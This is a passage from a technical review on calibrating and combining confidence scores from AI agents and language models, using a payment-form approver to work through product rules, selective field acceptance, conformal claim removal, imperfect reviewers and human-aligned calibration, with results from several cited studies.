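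A forecast that works for one approver can also fail another. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) points out that good calibration is essential where two actions have equal expected losses, and that this point differs from person to person. Suppose the accountant's threshold is 0.9, and she approves 1,000 forms. Half score 0.995, but only 97% of those are entirely right. The other half score 0.92, and 94.5% of those are entirely right. The average score and the overall share of entirely right forms are both 95.75%, so her losses exactly match the prediction.

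Her colleague handles larger payments and loses 100 on any form with a mistake, so his threshold is 0.99. If he receives the same forms, he approves the 500 with a score of 0.995 and expects to lose 250. But 15 of them contain mistakes, so he loses 1,500, while reviewing all 500 would have cost 500.

Kiyani and colleagues' result suggests testing the forecasts for both people's decisions. If the forecasts pass all the tests, both people can follow them. Gopalan and colleagues prove a related result for isotonic regression, the relabelling method that keeps scores in order. For a single yes-or-no event, one such correction does about as well on each person's loss as the best order-preserving correction for that loss, without being fitted to any one person's loss. The accountant and her colleague could therefore share a score for "every field is right", despite their different thresholds.

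Relabelling can't help if two people need different events and the score doesn't distinguish the relevant cases. Suppose two agents each fill in 500 forms and get half of them entirely right. The first agent's failed forms each have one wrong field, while the second's have all ten wrong. A calibrated whole-answer score can be 0.5 for every form. Suppose also that an approver loses 1 for each form she reviews and 10 for each form she approves with two or more wrong fields. She would lose nothing by approving the first agent's forms, but an average of 5 on each of the second's. If she sees only the 0.5, her best policy is to review all 1,000 forms, for a total loss of 1,000. A calibrated score for "at most one field is wrong" could be 1 for the first agent's forms and 0.5 for the second's, which would let her review only the second's and halve her loss.

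## Can scores for the parts be combined into a score for the whole?

An approver often has a score for each part of an answer but needs the probability that the whole answer is right. Suppose a form has n fields, and field i is right with probability pᵢ. If nobody knows how the errors depend on each other, all we can say is that

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P(every field is right) ≤ the smallest pᵢ,

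with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. The probability reaches the lower limit when no form ever has two errors, because the chances of error then simply add up. It reaches the upper limit when every form with an error has one in its least reliable field. For ten fields at 0.95 each, the limits are 0.5 and 0.95.

Sometimes the limits are enough to make a decision. Suppose the accountant's threshold is 0.9. If each of ten fields has a 0.99 probability of being right, she can approve the form, because the probability that it is entirely right is at least 0.9 even in the worst case. If any field has a probability below 0.9, she should review the form, however high the others are. Between these cases, she needs to know how likely the errors are to occur together.

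For two parts, one more number is enough. If ρ is the correlation between the first part being right and the second being right, Lin and colleagues give the formula

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If errors in the parts are uncorrelated, the probability that the whole answer is right is the product of the probabilities for its parts. For two fields that are each right 95% of the time, that is 0.9025. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 0.926, and a perfect correlation to 0.95. Negative correlation can lower it only to 0.9, because independent errors this rare hardly ever coincide anyway. So for two reliable parts, multiplying gives an estimate that is either about right or too low.

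With three parts, the accuracy of each part and the correlation between every pair still don't determine how often the whole answer is right. Suppose a form has three fields, each right half the time, and every pair is uncorrelated. This can happen if the number of errors on a form is always even and the four possible patterns are equally common, in which case all three fields are right on a quarter of the forms. It can also happen if the number is always odd, again with four equally common patterns, and then no form is entirely right. Multiplying the three scores gives one eighth in both cases.

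### Why calibrated scores don't multiply

Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that the product of calibrated step scores can be miscalibrated. An agent carries out two steps, which both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. The whole task also succeeds half the time, but the product of the scores is 0.25. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the scores of 0.5 are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds. No formula that uses only the two scores can give 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

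Multiplication is exact if each factor is a conditional probability:

P(all right) = P(1 right) × P(2 right, given 1 right) × P(3 right, given 1 and 2 right) × …

The product is 0.5 × 1 when both steps succeed on heads and 0.5 × 0 when they need opposite results. For the agent whose only possible mistake is opening the wrong invoice, the first factor is 0.95 and the other nine are 1, because a correct payee means that the agent opened the right invoice.

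To multiply the scores for the parts into a score for the whole, a developer needs each score to be the probability that a part is right given that all the earlier parts are right, not just the probability that it is right. An agent's confidence in its current step may not be this conditional probability, because the agent may not have noticed an earlier mistake.

Lin and colleagues use the conditional version to bound the error from multiplying ordinary accuracies. Let pₖ be the overall accuracy of part k, and let qₖ be its accuracy when all the earlier parts are right. Then

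|P(all right) − p₁p₂…pₙ| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + … + |qₙ − pₙ|.

For the agent that opens the wrong invoice, each of the nine gaps is 0.05, so the bound is 0.45. The actual error is about 0.35.

Each gap has a formula of its own:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that all the parts before k are right, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and part k being right. The last square root is 1/3 when Rₖ₋₁ is 0.9 and 3 when Rₖ₋₁ is 0.1, so the same correlation matters more as a task gets longer and it becomes less likely that every earlier part is right. The bound also gets looser. For 20 steps with 90% accuracy, it exceeds 1, and is therefore useless as a bound on a probability, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

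### Multiplying the scores an agent reports

In practice, people multiply the scores that an agent reports, which may differ from its true accuracies. Lin and colleagues separate the two sources of error:

product of scores − P(all right) = (product of scores − product of accuracies) − (P(all right) − product of accuracies).

If the agent is overconfident about every part, the first bracket is positive, which makes the product too high. If errors cluster, the second bracket is positive, and the formula subtracts it, which makes the product too low. So clustered errors can't explain a product that greatly overestimates success.

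Multiplying calibrated scores can give a different, and sometimes more accurate, result than multiplying the parts' overall accuracies, because the scores may rise and fall together. Suppose half of all invoices are clear scans, on which two fields are always right. The other half are blurred, and each field is independently right half the time. Each field has an overall accuracy of 75%, so multiplying the accuracies gives 0.5625, but both fields are right on 62.5% of invoices. If the agent scores each field 1 on clear scans and 0.5 on blurred ones, the products are 1 and 0.25, which match how often both fields are right on each kind of scan. The errors cluster only because some scans are blurred, and the scores already reflect that. Multiplying the scores gives the wrong result when the parts share a cause of error that the scores don't reflect.

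### Counting a step as correct if the task can still succeed

So far, the whole answer has counted as right exactly when every part is right. That doesn't hold for an agent that can repair its mistakes, because it can succeed despite a wrong step. Lin and colleagues consider another definition, under which a step is correct if the task can still succeed after it. The task then succeeds exactly when every step is correct, even if the agent had to repair a mistake.

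In the example where the steps need opposite results from the coin, the first step is now never correct, because it either fails or leaves the second step certain to fail. A score of 0.5 for the first step is therefore no longer calibrated, so the example no longer shows that calibrated scores can have a misleading product.

The drawback is that nobody can observe during a task whether it can still succeed, and estimating this is as hard as estimating confidence in the whole answer. The new definition also doesn't make it safe to multiply ordinary probabilities. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, their scores of 0.5 are still calibrated, but the product, 0.25, is still too low. Multiplying is unnecessary under the new definition anyway. A task that can still succeed after its last step could also have succeeded after every earlier one, so the last step's score is already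 the probability of success. Hathidara trains the score at every step to predict the final outcome directly.

### How strongly errors cluster in practice

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between errors in two experiments. In the first, the language model Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, which were either school maths problems or trivia. The model answered each chain in one conversation or in four separate ones. There were 150 chains of each type.

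| Questions | Conversation | Chains entirely right | Calibration error of the product | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Shared | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.089 |
| Maths | Separate | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| Trivia | Shared | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.001 |
| Trivia | Separate | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.019 |

The products of the scores were too high because the model was overconfident. Its confidence averaged 0.90 to 0.98, but only 73 to 79% of its answers were right. For the maths chains in a shared conversation, the average product of the scores was 0.840, while the product of the accuracies was 0.372 and the true share of perfect chains was 0.420. Overconfidence raised the estimate by 0.468, and clustering offset only 0.048 of that.

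These results are weak evidence that errors cluster. Only one of the four correlations was clearly above zero, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.159 and no correction for testing four. The results also do little to show that errors don't cluster in real agents, because the questions were unrelated and the model never had to use an earlier answer in a later one.

The second experiment used ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, where each action affects what the agent can do next. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, with up to 50 steps per attempt. ALFWorld includes a planner that can work out the remaining steps from any position, so Lin and colleagues could label every step. Their main definition counts a step as right if it doesn't make the remaining plan longer. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 416 attempts.

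Some games are harder than others, which can make errors look related even if one mistake never leads to another. Lin and colleagues therefore compared repeated attempts at the same game. The table shows the correlation between a step being right and all earlier steps being right.

| What counts as a right step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't lengthen the remaining plan | 0.035 | 0.021 |
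| The game allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| It makes progress towards the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

All six correlations are positive, although the interval for Llama under the main definition includes zero. Almost every step meets that definition, so there is little variation to measure.

Small correlations can still have a large effect over many steps. Under the main definition, multiplying Qwen's step accuracies gives a 0.490 chance of 20 right steps in a row, but the true figure was 0.622. For 50 steps, multiplication gives 0.139, but the true figure was 0.274. Someone who used these products to decide which work to review would review too much of it.

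The step scores the agents reported made this worse. Both models' scores were too low on average at each of the 50 steps, so underconfidence and clustering both lowered the product. In the question chains, overconfidence had made the product far too high, so a correction that worked for one experiment would increase the error in the other.

In ALFWorld, even a perfect estimate of whether every step was right would not have perfectly predicted success. Of Qwen's attempts, 201 included a wrong step. The agent later recovered from the mistake in about 60% of these, but only 10% of the 201 succeeded, because recovering used up too many steps. The figures also imply that about a fifth of the attempts without any wrong step failed. This is possible because a step that achieves nothing still counts as right under the main definition.

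### Last score, mean, minimum and product

Developers often combine step scores with a simple rule instead. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a study of confidence in agents, tests the mean, the minimum, the first score and the last score. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rule called "product" that is actually a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), so it doesn't estimate the chance that every step is right.

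Suppose a form has four fields, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 of being right. The chance that all four are right must lie between 0.81 and 0.90.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Last score | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.953 |
| Geometric mean | 0.952 |
| Minimum | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.821 |

The last score and both means are higher than the true probability can be. A mean is never below the smallest score, so it can equal the whole-answer probability only if all the scores are equal and the errors always occur together. The minimum is the highest possible value, and it is right only if every faulty form has an error in the second field. At a threshold of 0.9, the accountant would approve this form under every rule except the product.

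The rules may still be useful for ranking answers. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, compared three of them on 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the results for a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting:

| Rule | Calibration error, ALFWorld | AUC, ALFWorld | Calibration error, WebShop | AUC, WebShop |
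|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.306 | 0.913 | 0.335 | 0.863 |
| Mean | 0.286 | 0.783 | 0.342 | 0.758 |
| Minimum | 0.255 | 0.667 | 0.329 | 0.608 |

The last score separated successes from failures best on both benchmarks. The minimum score had the lowest calibration error, but that may only be because it gives lower numbers, which partly offset the agent's overconfidence.

None of these rules gave good probabilities. The agent completed 63.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, so a constant score of 0.636 would have had a squared error of about 0.232, while the three rules had errors between 0.236 and 0.272. The gap was larger in WebShop, where the rules had errors of at least 0.288 and a constant would have had an error of about 0.207. The last score is still the best starting point, because relabelling can correct its level while preserving its order.

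The last score probably works well because the agent has by then seen the results of its actions. When the agent also kept its earlier confidence scores and the reasons for them in its context, the last score's calibration error in ALFWorld fell from 0.306 to 0.109. An agent filling in a payment form may not see such results. If the last field is a memo line, its score may be unrelated to whether the account number is right.

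In their theoretical section, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues approximate the chance of an error-free attempt by either the product of the step scores or their minimum. They call the minimum "conservative", but if the step scores are accurate, it is the highest that chance could be. They didn't test the product.

Lin and colleagues tested the running product of the scores by comparing it at each step with the eventual outcome. In ALFWorld, the product had an AUC of 0.732 for Qwen and 0.662 for Llama. A baseline that used only the step number did better, at 0.755 and 0.768, and was much better calibrated. Every score below 1 lowers the product, so the product partly reflects the number of steps taken, and long attempts in ALFWorld usually fail. On HotpotQA questions, where most attempts took three steps, the product did better, with an AUC of 0.630 against 0.562 for the step number.

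With enough labelled outcomes, a developer can learn a rule for combining scores, as Zhang and colleagues did to score whole attempts. For the question chains, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple model that used the chain length and the mean, minimum, maximum and product of the scores. It cut the calibration error from 0.36–0.53 to 0.04–0.18. The model ignored dependence between the answers, so the improvement came from correcting overconfidence.

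### Do models' own scores obey the product rule?

A developer could also ask a model for the conditional probabilities and multiply them. This works only if the model's scores are consistent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested this consistency on two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" By the product rule, confidence in the full answer should equal confidence in the correct first answer (Steven Spielberg) multiplied by confidence in the second answer given the first.

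One study used three measures of confidence for a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. The share of 16 sampled answers that agreed differed from the product rule by 0.257 on average. The probability the model gave to the word "True" when checking its answer differed by 0.268, and the confidence the model stated differed by only 0.060.

The model's confidence on the full question should also never exceed its confidence on the second step with the first answer supplied, because the full question includes that step. This rule failed on 31.0% of questions when confidence was based on agreement and on 4.9% when the model stated its confidence.

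Stated confidence passed easily because it was nearly always close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1. A program that printed 1 for everything would pass both tests perfectly. On SimpleQA, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.559, compared with 0.825 for agreement. It also failed a test of whether the probabilities of competing answers to a question add up to 1, with totals that were off by about 5 on average.

The 31% figure probably overstates how inconsistent the model is, because the test supplies the correct first answer even if the model doesn't believe it. Suppose the model believes that George Lucas directed *Jaws* and knows that Lucas was born in Modesto. It can be confident that the director of *Jaws* was born in Modesto but less sure where Spielberg was born, without breaking any rule of probability.

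Sampling adds noise too. With 16 samples, the standard error of an agreement score can be as high as 0.125, so two equal probabilities will often get different scores by chance. In a separate test, rephrasing a question also changed the agreement score, by 0.163 on average.

Matta and colleagues found violation rates between 14% and 40% for five other models, but the standard errors were 7 to 9 percentage points. Asking one of these models, Llama-3-8B, to reason step by step reduced its average deviation from the product rule, which was 0.244, to 0.144.

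An approver who receives a whole-answer score and the conditional scores can still use the product rule as a check, by comparing the whole-answer score with the product of the conditional scores. If the two differ widely, at least one of the scores is wrong. If they agree, she should also look at whether the scores vary from form to form, since a model that always gives scores of 100% will pass the first check every time.

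## Can the approver accept or repair parts separately?

If an accountant can correct one field and approve the rest, she may not need the probability that the whole form is right. Suppose nine of a form's ten fields each have a 0.99 probability of being right, and the tenth has a 0.6 probability. Each wrong field adds $3 to her costs. Checking one field costs $0.10, and checking the whole form costs $1. Assume for now that she finds and fixes every error in the fields she checks.

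| Choice | Cost of checking | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the form as it stands | $0 | $1.47 | $1.47 |
| Check the whole form | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Check only the doubtful field | $0.10 | $0.27 | $0.37 |

With an additive loss, she can decide about each field without looking at the others. Here, a field is worth checking if its score is below 1 − 0.10/3, or about 0.967.

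The saving disappears if most of the work is in opening the form. Suppose it costs $0.80 to open the form and find the original invoice, and $0.02 to check each field. Checking only the doubtful field costs $0.82, and the remaining errors bring the total to $1.09. Checking the whole form costs $1, so she should do that instead.

If a single error spoils the form, repairing one field helps only when all the others are right. With a loss of L for any error, checking one field and stopping there is worth

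L × P(this field is the only wrong one).

The three agents each get 95% of the fields right on ten-field forms. With L = 10, checking one field saves an average of 0.5 for the agent that never makes two errors on one form, about 0.32 for the agent whose errors are independent, and nothing for the agent whose errors always occur together.

For the agent whose errors always occur together, though, checking one field shows whether the other nine are right. If each check costs 0.10, the accountant can check one field and go on to the rest only if it is wrong. That costs 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.145 per form on average, compared with 0.5 for approving every form unchecked and 1 for checking every field.

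### Limiting errors among accepted fields

A company can have software accept the fields with high scores and send the rest to a person. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tested whether this can keep the error rate among accepted fields below a chosen limit. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the text of 800 shop receipts and got 49.0% of them right.

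The usual method uses past fields marked right or wrong. For a limit of 10%, the developer picks the lowest threshold at which

(1 + number of wrong accepted fields) / (1 + number of accepted fields) ≤ 0.10.

Adding the ones guards against small samples. For example, even if every accepted field is right, at least nine are needed to pass. Gurram found three ways this method can fail.

Fields on the same receipt tend to be right or wrong together, so they gave only about half as much information as the same number of independent fields. In one test, the average error rate was 10.5%, only slightly above the 10% limit, but the rate exceeded that limit in half of the random splits of the data.

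If developers train the scoring program and choose the threshold on the same fields, the scores look better on those fields than they will on new ones. In that setup, the software accepted 41.6% of the fields, but 12.7% of the accepted fields were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the limit in 95% of the splits. Using separate receipts for training and for choosing the threshold solved the problem.

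Tied scores caused the other failure. Gurram's system had skipped a processing step, which left one of its signals at zero for every field, so many fields received identical scores. A threshold has to accept all the fields with a given score or none of them. The smallest group any candidate threshold could accept had 245 fields, 11.4% of them wrong, so no threshold could pass.

After these corrections, the results depended heavily on how strict a guarantee Gurram required:

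| What stays at or below 10% | Fields accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate, averaged over many calibration samples | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| The error rate, with 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| The same, with a correction for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| The average error rate per receipt, with 90% confidence, if receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% |

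The first row's results also came from a better scoring program, so the stricter guarantees account for only part of the drop. Under the first row's guarantee, the error rate still exceeded 10% in 47.5% of the splits. The last row's guarantee rests on the most realistic assumption, but in 47.5% of the splits it allowed no fields to be accepted.

Three people then rechecked 149 of the fields that a similar version had accepted and found two wrong (1.3%), whereas 9.7% of that version's accepted fields were wrong according to the automatic labels. Gurram explains that the automatic labels were too harsh, since 21% of the fields labelled wrong on these receipts were right. Correcting 21% of the errors would lower 9.7% only to about 7.7%, so the mislabelled fields were probably concentrated among the accepted ones, because a right answer tends to get a high score even when its label is wrong.

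The receipts averaged about 17 fields. With 32% of fields accepted, about 12 per receipt would still need review, so the accountant would have to open almost every receipt. She would save time only if checking 12 fields is much quicker than checking all 17.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, had more success in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* with what banks call straight-through processing, in which software approves extracted values without human review. Their scoring program combines the legibility of the page, the usual position of each field and checks on the value, including whether a second model reads it the same way. The table shows the percentage of fields the program approved at three limits on the error rate.

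| Documents | Limit 5% | Limit 10% | Limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4 | 72.3 | 81.6 |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3 | 70.8 | 83.8 |

When the software relied on either the models' stated confidence or the agreement among their samples, it could approve at most 7.0% of fields at the 10% limit. Sampling failed partly because a model that misreads a field often misreads it the same way every time. The real invoices are probably a better guide to what a company should expect, because the synthetic ones have clean, regular templates.

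### The share of errors and the chance of any error

Jin and colleagues describe a single wrongly approved value, such as a misread account number, as a critical error. But a 10% limit allows one approved field in ten to be wrong. In their test, the models extracted about ten fields from each real invoice, and the software approved about half of them. Suppose it approves exactly five fields on each of 1,000 invoices, and 10% of those fields are wrong. The 500 errors could affect from 100 to 500 invoices. If the errors are independent, about 410 invoices contain a wrong approved field.

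The two kinds of limit are related. If the software accepts m fields on a form and V of them are wrong, the share of errors is V/m. This is never more than 1, and it is zero when there are no errors. Averaging over forms gives

average share of errors ≤ chance of any error ≤ m × average share of errors.

A limit on the chance of any error therefore also limits the share of accepted fields that are wrong. But with m accepted fields, a limit on that share has to be m times stricter to guarantee the same chance. If a form has five accepted fields, the average share must be at most 2% to ensure that no more than 10% of forms contain an error, however the errors cluster. Far fewer fields would be approved under a limit that strict. On the real invoices, just lowering the limit from 10% to 5% cut the proportion of fields approved from 49.4% to 28.1%.

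If wrong fields cause separate losses that add up, the accountant can use the share of fields that are wrong. But she needs a limit on the chance of any error if one wrong field can misdirect the whole payment.

### Removing the doubtful parts

An agent can also limit the chance of any error by giving a shorter answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split a language model's answer into claims and remove the doubtful ones until all the remaining claims are correct with a chosen probability.

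In a simple version, a developer takes 99 past answers whose claims people have marked right or wrong, and scores every claim. For each answer, the developer writes down the highest score of any wrong claim, or zero if there were none. Removing every claim at or below that score would have left only right ones. To leave only right claims 90% of the time, the developer sorts the 99 recorded scores and uses the 90th smallest as the cutoff. The system then removes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the cutoff.

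This works because, if the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 past ones, its highest wrong score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the cutoff is therefore at least 90%, and in that case the system removes every wrong claim. The argument doesn't require errors within an answer to be independent or the scores to be calibrated, though poor scores make the system remove more claims.

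The guarantee is that everything left in the answer is right, so it is still a whole-answer guarantee, but for a shorter answer. The 90% is an average over all answers, so every shortened answer gets the same nominal probability of being right, and the number alone has no sharpness. A reader can tell which answers were doubtful only from how much the system removed. An answer with nothing left counts as right.

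The method belongs to *conformal prediction*, which usually produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For example, an accountant might see two possible dates for an invoice. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that such a set doesn't show which answer is more credible, so people must find their own way of choosing between them. Removing claims avoids this problem because the reader still gets a single answer.

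However, removing a claim can leave others without support. If an answer works out a discount and then subtracts it from the price, the final price makes little sense without the discount. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

A payment form needs an account number, but the system can leave the field blank for the accountant to fill in. She would then know that all the completed fields are right on at least 90% of forms. This is useful if she can fill in the blanks without checking the whole form. If her software accepts only finished forms and sends all others for a full review, the partly completed forms save her no work.

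### Reviewers who make mistakes

Under Lonkar's rule for imperfect reviewers, a form is worth reviewing when q < 1 − r − c/L. The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. Approving the form without review loses (1 − q)L on average, where q is the probability that the form is right. Reviewing it loses c + rL on average, where r is the probability that an error remains afterwards. Review is better when c + rL < (1 − q)L, and dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule.

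Suppose a review costs $2, an error costs $40, and errors remain on 8% of reviewed forms. The accountant should then approve a form without review only if its probability of being right is above 1 − 0.08 − 2/40 = 0.87. At a probability of 0.8, approving the form costs $8 on average and sending it for review costs $2 + $3.20 = $5.20, so she should send it. At 0.9, approving it costs $4 on average and review still costs $5.20, so she should approve it. With a perfect reviewer, review would cost only $2, and she should send both forms.

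The rule assumes that r is the same for every form. This becomes strange for forms that are very likely to be right. If q is 0.97, a review would raise the chance of an error from 3% to 8%. Lonkar suggests measuring separately how often reviewers accept the machine's errors and how often they change something that was already right. Suppose reviewers fix a fraction f of the wrong forms and spoil a fraction s of the right ones. A review then lowers the chance of an error by (1 − q)f − qs, and is worthwhile when

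q < (f − c/L) / (f + s).

With the same costs, the threshold is about 0.915 for a reviewer who fixes 80% of wrong forms and spoils 2% of right ones. Even if reviews were free, the threshold would rise only to 0.976, because above that the reviewer would introduce more errors than they removed.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of harm can be severe when software interrupts an agent. They trained a small model that predicted agent failures with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On HotpotQA, these interruptions reduced the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to at most 38.5%. Another agent lost at most a few percentage points.

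Vasudev and colleagues derive the same condition as above, but leave out the burden of review. If interruptions rescue a fraction f of failing attempts and ruin a fraction s of successful ones, they help overall only if the agent's failure rate is above s/(f + s). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Interruptions rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent's failure rate was above this threshold, so interruptions should have helped slightly. In the full test, the best method raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

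These figures show whether a particular way of interrupting an agent is worth using at all. Human reviewers may do less damage, but a company still can't tell how much review will help just from how well a score predicts errors. It also has to measure what happens after the review.

### Reviewer workload

The fractions f and s can change with the number of reviews. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review evidence that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Long use of automation can also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Some experienced programmers, for example, trusted that an agent would do what its plan said, or assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. This is a position paper, but much of its evidence comes from studies of people at work.

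*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the effect of workload on a reviewer, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first. After a certain number of reviews, its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

| Reviews before reliability falls | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
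|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending everything to the reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending a well-chosen part. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, so a company can't use the simulation to learn how many reviews its own staff can handle.

A similar effect could occur with payment forms. Suppose an accountant receives 100 forms a day. Half have a 0.95 chance of being right and half have a 0.6 chance, so about 22.5 forms contain errors. If she reviews only the doubtful half and catches 95% of the errors there, 3.5 errors get through: one on the forms she reviewed and 2.5 on the rest. If she reviews all 100, which is twice the work, and her success rate drops to 80%, 4.5 errors get through.

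When workload matters, the approval threshold therefore can't be set one form at a time, because each extra review can make the others worse. Lonkar's framework partly handles this by limiting the share of documents sent to review or the total reviewer hours. Field scores are more valuable under a limit on hours, because a reviewer who checks only two fields on each form can get through more forms. But if she trusts the scores too much, she may miss an error in a field she wasn't asked to check.

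### Errors that can be undone

Two actions can be equally likely to be wrong and still call for different decisions. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. To capture the difference, they use the *intervention advantage*, the expected improvement from stepping in instead of letting the agent continue:

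E[U | intervene, history] − E[U | continue, history].

U measures how good the final result is, and the history is everything the agent has done and seen so far. Suppose each action has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a perfect review lowers U by 1. If opening the wrong file lowers U by 0.5, the review prevents an average loss of 0.05, so its advantage is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95. If sending the email to the wrong person lowers U by 50, the review prevents an average loss of 5, so its advantage is 5 − 1 = 4. Both actions have a confidence score of 0.9, but only the email is worth reviewing.

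Many errors fall between these extremes, because people can undo them if they notice in time. Suppose a wrong payment loses the company $100 unless the company reverses it, and the company catches 90% of wrong payments early enough to reverse them for $2 each. The average loss from a wrong payment is then 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $100 = $11.80. If a perfect review costs $1, the accountant should approve payments with a score of at least 0.915. If no payment could be reversed, she would need a score of at least 0.99.

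A single form can also contain both kinds of error. A wrong account number might lose the money for good, whereas the accountant can correct a wrong budget code next month. She could therefore ask for one score for whether all the fields that can't be corrected later are right, and use it to decide whether to release the payment. She could use separate scores for the other fields to decide which to check when she has time.

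An agent in the middle of a task may undo its own error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents often recover from errors within a few steps, so a problem may be over by the time outside help takes effect. The information available when an error occurred helped predict whether the agent would recover. For someone deciding whether to step in, it is therefore more useful to estimate the chance that the agent won't fix an error than the chance that a step is wrong. Even a successful recovery can come too late, as it often did in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment.

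### Approvers with information of their own

An accountant may know that a supplier has just changed banks, even though nothing on the invoice shows it. Hullman and colleagues explain that she may then do worse by following even a calibrated score than by using her own knowledge. In the most extreme case, the model's inputs contain no useful information, while her own information is enough to determine the right answer.

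She might try to combine the two by trusting a form more when either the score or her own confidence is higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this sensible approach can fail even when the score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose she feels more confident about suppliers she knows, and the agent gives higher scores to forms that resemble past invoices. A duplicate invoice from a familiar supplier would then look good to her and also get a high score. With 100 forms in each group, the results might be:

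| Agent's score | Her own confidence | Share of forms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Low | 60% |
| 0.8 | High | 100% |
| 0.9 | Low | 95% |
| 0.9 | High | 85% |

The scores are calibrated, since 80% of the forms with a score of 0.8 are right, as are 90% of those with 0.9. Her confidence is also informative, because 92.5% of the forms she feels good about are right, compared with 77.5% of the others. But forms are right less often when the score and her confidence are both high than when only one is.

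If an error adds 10 to the loss and a perfect review adds 1, her threshold is 0.9. The best policy is to review the first and last groups, for a total loss of 250. She is unlikely to discover this policy, because she would have to approve a form she doubts and review a similar one she doesn't. If a higher score or higher confidence of her own never makes her trust a form less, the best she can do is review only the first group, for a loss of 300.

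Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score *aligned* with a person's confidence if this reversal never happens. If b and h are the score and the person's confidence for one group of cases, and b′ and h′ are at least as high, alignment requires

P(right | b, h) ≤ P(right | b′, h′).

With perfect alignment, at least one best policy always gives more trust when the score and the person's own confidence are higher. If alignment is slightly violated, the best policy of this kind does only slightly worse. A developer can achieve alignment through multicalibration, using the person's confidence levels as the groups. For the forms above, the new scores would be 0.6, 1, 0.95 and 0.85, and the accountant could just apply her threshold of 0.9 to them.

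The system needs the approver's confidence before it can calculate these scores. Asking for it early has another benefit, because Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before making their own. But she has to look at a form before she can judge it, which takes much of the time that automatic approval was supposed to save. The method therefore suits forms she would open anyway.

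Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red, and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied which cards each group tended to see, which changed how well people's own confidence aligned with the AI's.

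When their first guess was the worse choice, people in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the better choice at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group. Recalibrating the AI for the poorly aligned group's levels of confidence reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but improved people's choices by only about two percentage points. A short card game may also be weak evidence about accountants, who can learn over months when to trust a score.

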